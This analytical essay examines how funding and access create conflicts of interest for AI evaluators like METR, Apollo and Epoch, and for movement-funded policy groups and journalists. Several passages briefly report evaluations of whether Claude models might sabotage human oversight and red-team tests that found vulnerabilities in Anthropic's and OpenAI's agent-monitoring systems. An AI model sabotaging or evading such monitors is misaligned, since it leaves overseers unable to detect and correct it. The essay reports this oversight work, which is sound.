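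The claim that Coefficient pays for METR has the least support. METR's website names more than a dozen supporters, and neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures is among them, though the list ends with "many others" and so doesn't rule them out. METR also keeps some funding information private. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes how METR sorts sensitive matters, including funding and its relationships with labs, into six levels of confidentiality. However, in 2022 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) recommended about $1.5 million for METR's parent at the time, the Alignment Research Center.

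METR has better-documented links to Anthropic's shareholders through other people. Its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, owns about 1% of Anthropic. Moskovitz also funded nearly half of SFF's main round in 2026. Schmidt Sciences supports METR too, and Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic in 2021, though he may have sold his shares since. Some of METR's individual donors work at Jane Street, a trading firm that bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024.

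METR also has large supporters with no obvious tie to Anthropic. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors brought together by TED, the conference organisation. The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute have also contributed, and METR has a small contract with the European AI Office. Some of these organisations could own Anthropic shares through an investment fund, particularly now that the company is public, but so could almost any large endowment.

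METR raised $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its list of supporters gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot work out from it how much of that money came from people who own part of Anthropic. SFF and Schmidt Sciences together expected to give about $84 million to the whole field in 2026. They are unlikely to have supplied half of METR's total, because that would have taken 42% of their expected giving, unless the commitments cover several years. Coefficient could have supplied much more, if it is one of the unnamed donors.

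Even if a large donor held Anthropic shares, a collapse in their value would cost METR only part of its budget. Suppose Good Ventures provided 30% of METR's budget and held 43% of its own assets in Anthropic shares. If the shares became worthless and Good Ventures cut its grants in proportion, METR would lose about 13% of its budget (0.30 × 0.43). That would hurt, but METR could survive it. Tallinn's wealth is far more concentrated in Anthropic, so a collapse in the shares could wipe out most of whatever SFF gives.

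METR's own rules deal with some of these risks. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and, in its conflict policy, that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". It also promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot remove when it assesses a company. METR's *Why donate?* says it cannot accept gifts made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. METR was less strict in a previous fundraising appeal, when it was open to gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts came to less than half of its funding.

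The stricter rule still covers employees but not shareholders. METR cannot accept anything from an Anthropic engineer with $1 million in shares, but it can accept a grant that SFF recommends from the fortune of Tallinn, whose shares are worth billions. The engineer works for the company that METR is judging and may know the staff involved, which is a reason to treat the two differently. But if METR's concern is that a donor might gain from a lenient report, Tallinn has much more to gain than the engineer.

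### Friends and former colleagues

*Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in The Blaze, summarises the New York Post's argument, which starts with Paul Christiano, Amodei's former colleague and housemate, who led the Alignment Research Center. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties to effective altruism as a student. Its chief scientist and several other staff came from the University of Oxford, which the Post associated with the movement.

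Most of this is weak evidence about METR today. METR left Christiano's organisation in 2023, and knowing a person's university doesn't help much in predicting how they would judge an Anthropic model. METR's own disclosures are more relevant. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR reported that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff.

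Gyges praised METR's candour but thought METR had understated the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to recuse themselves. Gyges argued that if regulators applied that standard to METR, it would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

Such a strict rule would be hard to apply because few people can do this work, and many of them learned it at a lab or alongside people who now work at one. Barnes herself worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, she said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its money. A ban on everyone with friends at Anthropic could leave too few qualified evaluators. METR could instead keep the people with the closest ties to a lab off reviews of that lab, so that the whole organisation would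 not have to be excluded.

### Three ways to pay for testing

If METR charged the labs for its work, it would need fewer donors with Anthropic shares, but it would then depend on the companies it tests. Apollo Research has chosen that arrangement. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn fair pay, as testers do in established industries, and says it generally asks clients for a fair market price. It publishes four rules on conflicts of interest:

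- It does not accept work where payment depends on the outcome.
- It does not accept separate grants or investments from organisations that it tests or expects to test.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation must stay out of that evaluation.
- It does not accept work that would misrepresent its research or results.

These rules prevent a lab from paying extra for a good result or adding a donation to a contract, but the lab can still choose a more lenient evaluator next time, as the polluting plants in Gujarat could. A market price does help, because an evaluator that charges enough to cover careful work has less reason to cut corners, and the labs are not doing it a favour by paying.

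Apollo's rules do not remove the influence of shareholders either. Macroscopic Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic, has also invested in Apollo. Apollo's ban on outside investments does not apply to this stake, because Apollo tests labs and not Macroscopic. To close that gap, Apollo would have to treat its investors' shareholdings as a conflict of interest.

Epoch AI takes donations and does paid work for labs and other clients. It says it charges at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidising its partners, and puts any profit into its public research. Its clients and partners have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It also invests some of its funds in a diversified portfolio that includes AI and semiconductor stocks, so it has a small financial interest in the industry's growth.

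| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from labs | None, but large amounts of free model access | Market-rate fees | Payment for particular projects |
| Main other income | Donations and a small EU contract | Investors and other customers | Donations and other clients |
| Main rule on conflicts | No gifts from frontier lab employees | Payment cannot depend on the outcome | Disclosure of industry sponsorship |
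| Remaining weakness | Donors may own shares in labs | Labs can hire another evaluator | Labs pay for tests that measure them |

### The FrontierMath episode

Epoch adopted its present commitment to disclosure after it released FrontierMath in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had paid for the work. FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original mathematics problems for testing AI models. Many would have taken a specialist hours or days, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the collection.

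On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch updated its paper at the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support. In January 2025 a LessWrong user reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's support. They therefore could not choose whether to help a frontier lab, and some might have refused.

OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions. A company that can see a test in advance could train a model on it, or learn which skills to focus on, while its competitors could not. Tamay Besiroglu, the Epoch co-founder who left that spring to start Mechanize, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch was holding back a separate set. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions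 to 50 of them to check for unfair advantage.

Besiroglu accepted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had stopped it from revealing the partnership until around the time o3 launched. He wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors earlier.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably let its model use more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI influenced which problems Epoch chose or how it marked the answers. But OpenAI's score drew the most attention in the days after the launch, when few readers knew that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of it.

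Epoch now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to its data. Before accepting a partner, it also asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes. Coefficient gave Epoch $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath, and Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot of a later version of unsolved problems. Epoch still works with OpenAI on FrontierMath and lists two pieces of work with it in 2026, one of them an audit of the data.

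Epoch would have given up little by insisting on a disclosure rule before it signed. Once it had signed, it could not be honest with its contributors without breaking the contract. METR avoids this particular problem by refusing the labs' money, but it also signs confidentiality agreements with them in return for access.

### Why access can matter more than money

METR could replace most of its many donors, but only Anthropic can let it examine Anthropic's unreleased models, interview the people who trained them or read internal records. Free model access also makes METR more dependent on the labs, because it uses the free tokens (units of text that AI companies charge to process) for general research and engineering as well as evaluations.

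In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for strong working relationships with companies influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. For example, METR allowed companies to leave the exercise silently and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

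The companies could decide which of their private evidence METR made public, but they had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and told them it was not asking for permission. It also stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions at a company's request, except where the report noted otherwise. This statement gives readers some protection against misleading cuts, but it does not cover details that METR thought were interesting and not essential. The companies removed some of these without any note in the text.

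The terms for embedded evaluators took shape that autumn. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in The Indian Express. The labs feared that evaluators would leak trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

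Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve full reports, but that it removed confidential information and evaluators could say whether it had made major cuts.

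Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

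| | METR at Anthropic | New evaluators at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the lab veto a report? | No | Yes, they need approval to publish | No |
| Can it redact? | Yes, in narrow categories | Yes, as a condition of approval | Yes, confidential information |
| Can it delay publication? | No such right reported | Yes, by withholding approval | It can request a delay |

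Anthropic is developing a level between these two, in which evaluators can publish without approval but see less than METR does. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started at the lowest level, reviewing one chapter of a risk report, and Anthropic said it might later give SecureBio more access and freedom. A trial period is sensible, since a lab cannot safely show everything to an organisation it barely knows. But a new evaluator then has to impress Anthropic before it can publish without permission, so it has the strongest reason to be agreeable during the trial.

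METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. This makes an unreasonable redaction more embarrassing for Anthropic, but readers still cannot judge who is right. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic and METR agreed in advance on the permitted categories of redaction. The six evaluators work separately from METR staff on other Anthropic projects, and those staff cannot see the evaluators' material.

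According to Clubic, Anthropic requires evaluators to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial conditions as an organisation. It less clearly meets the operational one, because six of its staff use Anthropic's offices, computers and free tokens. If all six are technical staff, they make up nearly a quarter of the 25 technical staff listed on METR's website, and METR would have to find other work for them if the arrangement ended.

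Gyges' strongest argument is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor or choose a more sympathetic one. A regulator appoints the supervisors and can act on what they find. Anthropic chose METR, no law obliges Anthropic to keep working with it, and METR cannot force the company to change anything. At the end of September, the leading AI companies signed a White House accord that provided for independent reviews. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reported that the accord gave no clear instructions for carrying them out, and that more than 200 researchers had signed an open letter demanding full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation.

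Anthropic would still have a reason not to end METR's access. Amodei made the arrangement part of a public commitment, so ending it suddenly after a harsh report would look like retaliation. But this protects METR only if people notice. Anthropic could more quietly give evaluators less data, answer questions slowly or favour another organisation for the next project, and it would have an innocent explanation for each step.

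### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's published work is direct evidence of whether it goes easy on Anthropic. It began reviewing the company's risk reports in October 2025, starting with a pilot report on whether Claude models might sabotage human oversight. The METR (2025) review drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR broadly accepted that the risk was very low but had doubts about parts of the argument. In the accompanying announcement, METR (2025) judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

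Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions as the two organisations exchanged evidence. Such an exchange can make a review more accurate, because the lab corrects errors and supplies missing facts, but it also lets the lab argue against unflattering passages before anyone else sees them. METR disclosed the exchange in an appendix.

METR was more open in the next case. In March 2026 it published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and explained how the reviews differed, so readers could see how its judgement changed after Anthropic revised the report (METR, 2026). For its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR used an internal draft review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's section on AI systems doing AI research.

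METR has also published findings unfavourable to Anthropic. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Zvi's summary, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

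On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published a review estimating that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. The findings were awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for the industry to slow down.

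Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR after years at Open Philanthropy, went further in her own comments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. She said this publicly, even though her career is a good example of the close connections that critics object to.

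METR warned readers that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings most important to METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that METR had been completely free to form its own view, and that many of its conclusions matched his. In remarks quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to speed up.

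This record counts against Bass's claim that METR cannot afford to criticise Anthropic. METR has found security weaknesses, questioned Anthropic's methods and complained about missing evidence. It has treated OpenAI similarly. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported that their three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system had also found new vulnerabilities. If METR were protecting Anthropic's share price, we might expect it to be kinder to Anthropic than to its main competitor. The comparison is rough, because the two tests covered different systems and METR could examine only part of Anthropic's.

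But a biased evaluator would publish some criticism too, if only to remain credible. Suppose an independent evaluator would criticise a lab's report 80% of the time and a biased one 60% of the time. Someone who started with even odds should raise their estimate that the evaluator is independent to 57% after one critical review, and to 70% after three. Critical reviews are therefore some evidence of independence, but someone who started out strongly suspicious would need to see many of them to be persuaded.

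The November review is especially hard to interpret because a finding that AI progress is accelerating could please both worried donors and hopeful shareholders. It supports the case for regulation, fits what many movement donors already believe, and gives investors reason to think Anthropic's technology is improving quickly. Bass's theory has a related weakness, because no METR review could clearly disprove it. He argues both that METR must protect Anthropic and that Anthropic's network profits from alarm about AI, so he could count either a mild review or a frightening one as confirmation.

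In a better test, another evaluator with different funders and no social ties to Anthropic would examine the same models with the same access. Only Anthropic can allow this comparison. By November 2026, METR was the only outside organisation it had given its highest level of access.

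## Do movement-funded policy groups and journalists speak for their donors?

Movement donors also fund people who advise governments, report on AI and campaign for laws. Critics say these people speak for their donors, or for Anthropic, in which some donors hold shares. This charge is easier to test than the similar one against METR, because policy groups take positions on particular laws and anyone can compare those positions with Anthropic's.

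### How the money enters public debate

A donor can fund a fellow in a senator's office, a think tank's research or a reporter in a newsroom. To influence elections, a donor can give to an advocacy nonprofit or a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on election advertising if it does not coordinate with candidates. American law requires different disclosures for each kind of funding.

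| Where the money goes | What US law makes public |
|---|---|
| Fellow in a Senate office | The office must report who pays any fellow who stays more than four weeks |
| Think tank or other charity | A private foundation must list its grants, but the charity need not name its donors |
| Newsroom | Generally nothing, though many newsrooms have their own rules |
| Advocacy nonprofit | It need not name its donors |
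| Super PAC | It must name its donors, but one of them can be an advocacy nonprofit |

A donor can stay anonymous by giving to an advocacy nonprofit that passes the money to a super PAC. Gifts to a candidate's own campaign are more transparent but much smaller. According to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, one person can give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, and federal records list donors once their gifts reach $200. Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 to candidates' campaigns by the end of March 2026.

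### Staff for Congress and the White House

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had in effect created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for such staff, and others also do so, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

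Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He also said government needs its own technical experts so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it.

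An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 complicates his reply. It said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though they need not hold any particular worldview. People who agreed with the funder may have been more likely to apply, even if nobody tested their beliefs. The conflict of interest was real, but Politico's evidence concerned access to lawmakers and did not show that a fellow had changed a bill to suit a donor or a lab.

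Critics of the RAND Corporation could point to specific proposals. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI in April and $10 million for biosecurity in May. It let RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who soon became one of Anthropic's first trustees, decide how to spend both grants. Also in April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because he had not finished it.

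RAND then helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their most powerful models. In a letter to Matheny on behalf of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to Congress. RAND said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and that its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis. But *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) reported that some RAND employees feared the organisation was being used to put effective altruism's ideas into policy.

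RAND clearly influenced the order, but there is much less evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced RAND. Matheny had already founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with Open Philanthropy's money, so he probably needed no persuading. The grants more likely gave more staff and time to people who already held these views, as when foundations channelled the civil rights movement by choosing which groups to support. Cruz overstated Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI when he called it their "charitable arm".

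Before joining RAND, Matheny worked in the Biden White House, where he hired Ben Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET to help with AI policy. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and that the federal government reimbursed the university every month. So taxpayers, rather than Open Philanthropy, ultimately paid for his White House work. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

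### Reporters and their salaries

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters for three months and places them in newsrooms for nine. Its *Fellowship* advertises salaries of $75,000 to $120,000. Tarbell depends heavily on Coefficient, which gave $23.1 million (89%) of the $26.0 million in grants listed in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Jaan Tallinn gave another 8%.

Tarbell has also begun to fund newsrooms directly. It plans to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first two grants, of $480,000 and $250,000, went to projects at the American broadcaster NPR (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

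In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal demands to nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter. NBC added a disclosure because the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story, was also a Tarbell donor. The institute's $150,000 was less than 1% of Tarbell's funding, which makes it an unlikely source of pressure. But NBC should have disclosed the link when it first published the story.

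Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors direct coverage, and that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. People at three of the host companies told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. The *Washington Examiner*'s *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among the most common topics. It reported no comparison with other AI reporters at the same newsrooms, so its review cannot show whether Tarbell changed the coverage. Those reporters may write about the same subjects, and the *Examiner* itself noted that negative headlines attract more readers.

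Any influence is more likely to come before a fellow starts reporting. Tarbell selects the applicants, designs their training and provides AI reporters free to newsrooms that are short of money. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. The fellowship could lead to more coverage of AI's risks, which Coefficient would presumably like, without anyone telling a reporter what to write. Tani thought fellows had produced some newsworthy stories, including some critical of Anthropic, but that editors should think twice before accepting reporters paid by a group with an ideological point of view.

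Tarbell also publishes Transformer, an AI news site funded mainly by Coefficient. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that funders neither choose nor review its stories, and it bars staff from owning shares in companies they cover. In April 2026 Transformer published two articles that embarrassed Anthropic and a group that Anthropic funds. The articles are good evidence that Transformer does not protect Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it is independent of Coefficient, which neither article criticised.

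### Public First Action

Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy nonprofit that supports AI regulation and works with three super PACs. Anthropic barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed. Many news outlets had assumed the money would pay for election advertising, and neither organisation had corrected them. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors.

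Although the restriction stops Public First Action from spending Anthropic's gift on election advertisements, the gift could let it spend more of other donors' money on them. Under tax rules, an advocacy nonprofit may not make election work its primary activity, which usually means keeping that work below half of its spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $20 million on educating the public, it could therefore spend almost $20 million from other donors on elections.

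Some of those other people are unknown. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to the super PACs. None of this could be Anthropic's restricted money, and the group had named no other donor. Six people had given to the super PACs directly, so the law required the committees to name them. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000. Public First Action's secrecy about its donors is hard to defend, even if it is legal and common, because the group lists transparency as a top priority for AI companies.

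Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that the Public First network had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic. After the November elections, the network said it had spent more than $63 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. If Anthropic barred all $40 million of its gifts from being used for election work, only the other $40 million raised by September could have paid for it, which is less than the network said it spent. The network may have raised more that autumn, or its spending figure may include advertising on issues. One such advertisement praised Congressman Josh Gottheimer and told voters to call him in support of AI safeguards. It may not count as election work under the tax rules because it did not tell anyone how to vote.

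### The industry's political groups

The main opposing network, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation. It has raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Transformer noted in April that the group's super PAC, unlike Public First's network, named all its donors. But Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, an advocacy nonprofit that keeps its donors private. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

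OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms, while Brockman gives in a personal capacity. He abandoned a second donation of $25 million after many of his employees objected, so they have some influence over him. Innovation Council Action, another advocacy nonprofit with undisclosed donors, planned to spend $100 million supporting the Trump administration's approach to AI. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, leads it.

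The two networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law requiring frontier labs to publish their safety protocols. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reports that together they spent $21.3 million on his congressional primary. NDTV Profit gives slightly different figures of $15 million for Bores and $8 million against him. He lost, although his side spent nearly twice as much. Across all races, 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but many of those 48 were in safe seats.

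During its legal fight with Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it, demanding documents that might connect them to him. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reports that the targets included the San Francisco Foundation and that OpenAI did not find the links it was looking for. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the subpoenas "an attempt to bully nonprofit critics". OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, defended them, but another senior employee, Joshua Achiam, said that the one sent to the policy group Encode "doesn't seem great". A company can have a legitimate reason to ask who is funding a campaign against it, but answering a broad subpoena is expensive for a small nonprofit. Criticising OpenAI can therefore lead to legal costs even for a group that takes no money from it.

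### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests rather than the public's. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had raised a related concern in 2023, when she feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licences that only a few companies could obtain, which would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for frontier models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones.

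Which of them is right depends on whom a rule covers. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 20% for one earning $50 million. A rule that exempts the smaller company gives it an advantage, at least until it wants to build a frontier model.

If movement-funded groups served Anthropic, we would expect them to support the rules it wants and to avoid or oppose those it dislikes, but their record is mixed.

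| Issue | Funded groups and their staff | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced AI, 2023 | RAND's Matheny and Alstott supported them | Co-founder Jack Clark opposed them |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund co-sponsored it | Asked for weaker enforcement, then gave it cautious approval |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Public First later backed its author for Congress | Supported it |
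| Limits on chip exports to China | Buchanan, from CSET, helped to design them | Supports them |
| State AI laws, 2026 | Public First wants states to stay free to regulate | Drafted a bill that would override much of state law |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In a public letter in July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to greatly narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. Anthropic was more supportive of SB 53, a later transparency law. Dario Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

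The dispute over state law is the most revealing, because Anthropic had by then supplied half of Public First Action's money. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in autumn 2026, would displace so much state law that Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. In November, Public First Action listed among its goals for 2027 a federal law that leaves states free to make their own rules, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), a Russian-language news report. A year earlier, Transformer had argued against accepting broad limits on state law in exchange for a federal law, though it was willing to limit state law on frontier safety alone.

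These disagreements are evidence against the simple version of the charge, that funded groups say what Anthropic wants. Their agreement with Anthropic on other issues does little to support it, because Anthropic's founders and many of the groups' staff come from the same movement and would probably favour similar laws anyway. On chip exports, the limits came before Anthropic's letter supporting them.

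Comparing positions on laws does not show which campaigns donors declined to fund. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has alleged that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence with the labs, according to a comment on the forum post *politico article on open phil horizon fellowship and ea*. The comment cites no internal document or rejected application. Tallinn has publicly supported a pause, so the allegation does not fit every major donor. But a funder could avoid the subject for fear of losing influence without saying so.

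## What happens when AI companies' own wealth pays for AI safety?

Most AI safety funding still comes from a fortune made at Facebook. Much larger sums may soon come from Anthropic and OpenAI, through their founders and staff, OpenAI's charity and a new fund at Anthropic. Many of the new donors will work at labs that their grantees test or criticise, and the amount they can give will rise and fall with the labs' share prices.

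### Promises, accounts and grants

Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. That is worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Early in 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge's value almost tripled within the year, although the founders had not promised any more of their equity.

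Employees can donate shares too, and Anthropic matches their donations. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that the company gives three shares for every share that longer-serving staff donate, and one for every share from newer staff. A longer-serving employee who donates $1 million of stock can send $4 million to charity. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion, or about $20 billion and $46 billion at the offer price.

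Employees donated some of these shares in August 2026, and in October Anthropic matched their gifts with about 28 million shares worth $2 billion, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. The employees' gifts must have been worth between $0.7 billion and $2 billion, depending on how many qualified for the higher match. Many staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the largest gifts are probably still to come.

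Donated shares may take years to become grants. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds. Fortune (2026) points out that donors can put off recommending grants indefinitely, and that these funds pay out only about a quarter of their assets a year. If the fund keeps the Anthropic stock, the employee who donated it no longer profits personally when the share price rises, but can recommend larger grants.

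The company's own contribution is less like a gift. In October Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, worth about $71 billion at the offer price, to a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50%. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than a charity, so it can choose between forms of giving. The fund cannot use the shares for lobbying or political donations. The announcement mentions large gifts to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people, with help for displaced workers as its main example. Anthropic will keep its safety research inside the business, so safety nonprofits may receive little from the fund.

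The OpenAI Foundation already makes grants. Its interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the New York Times, says the foundation has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

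| Source | Promised | Already set aside | Grants paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112B | No public total | No public total |
| Anthropic's employees | About $20B | $0.7B to $2B in August 2026 | No public total |
| Anthropic's matching scheme | About $46B | $2B in October 2026 | No public total |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $71B | Anthropic still owns the fund | No public total |
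| OpenAI Foundation | $25B, over an unstated period | $167B stake at the end of 2025 | $41M in 2025, several hundred million in 2026 |

The first two rows may overlap, since the founders are also employees.

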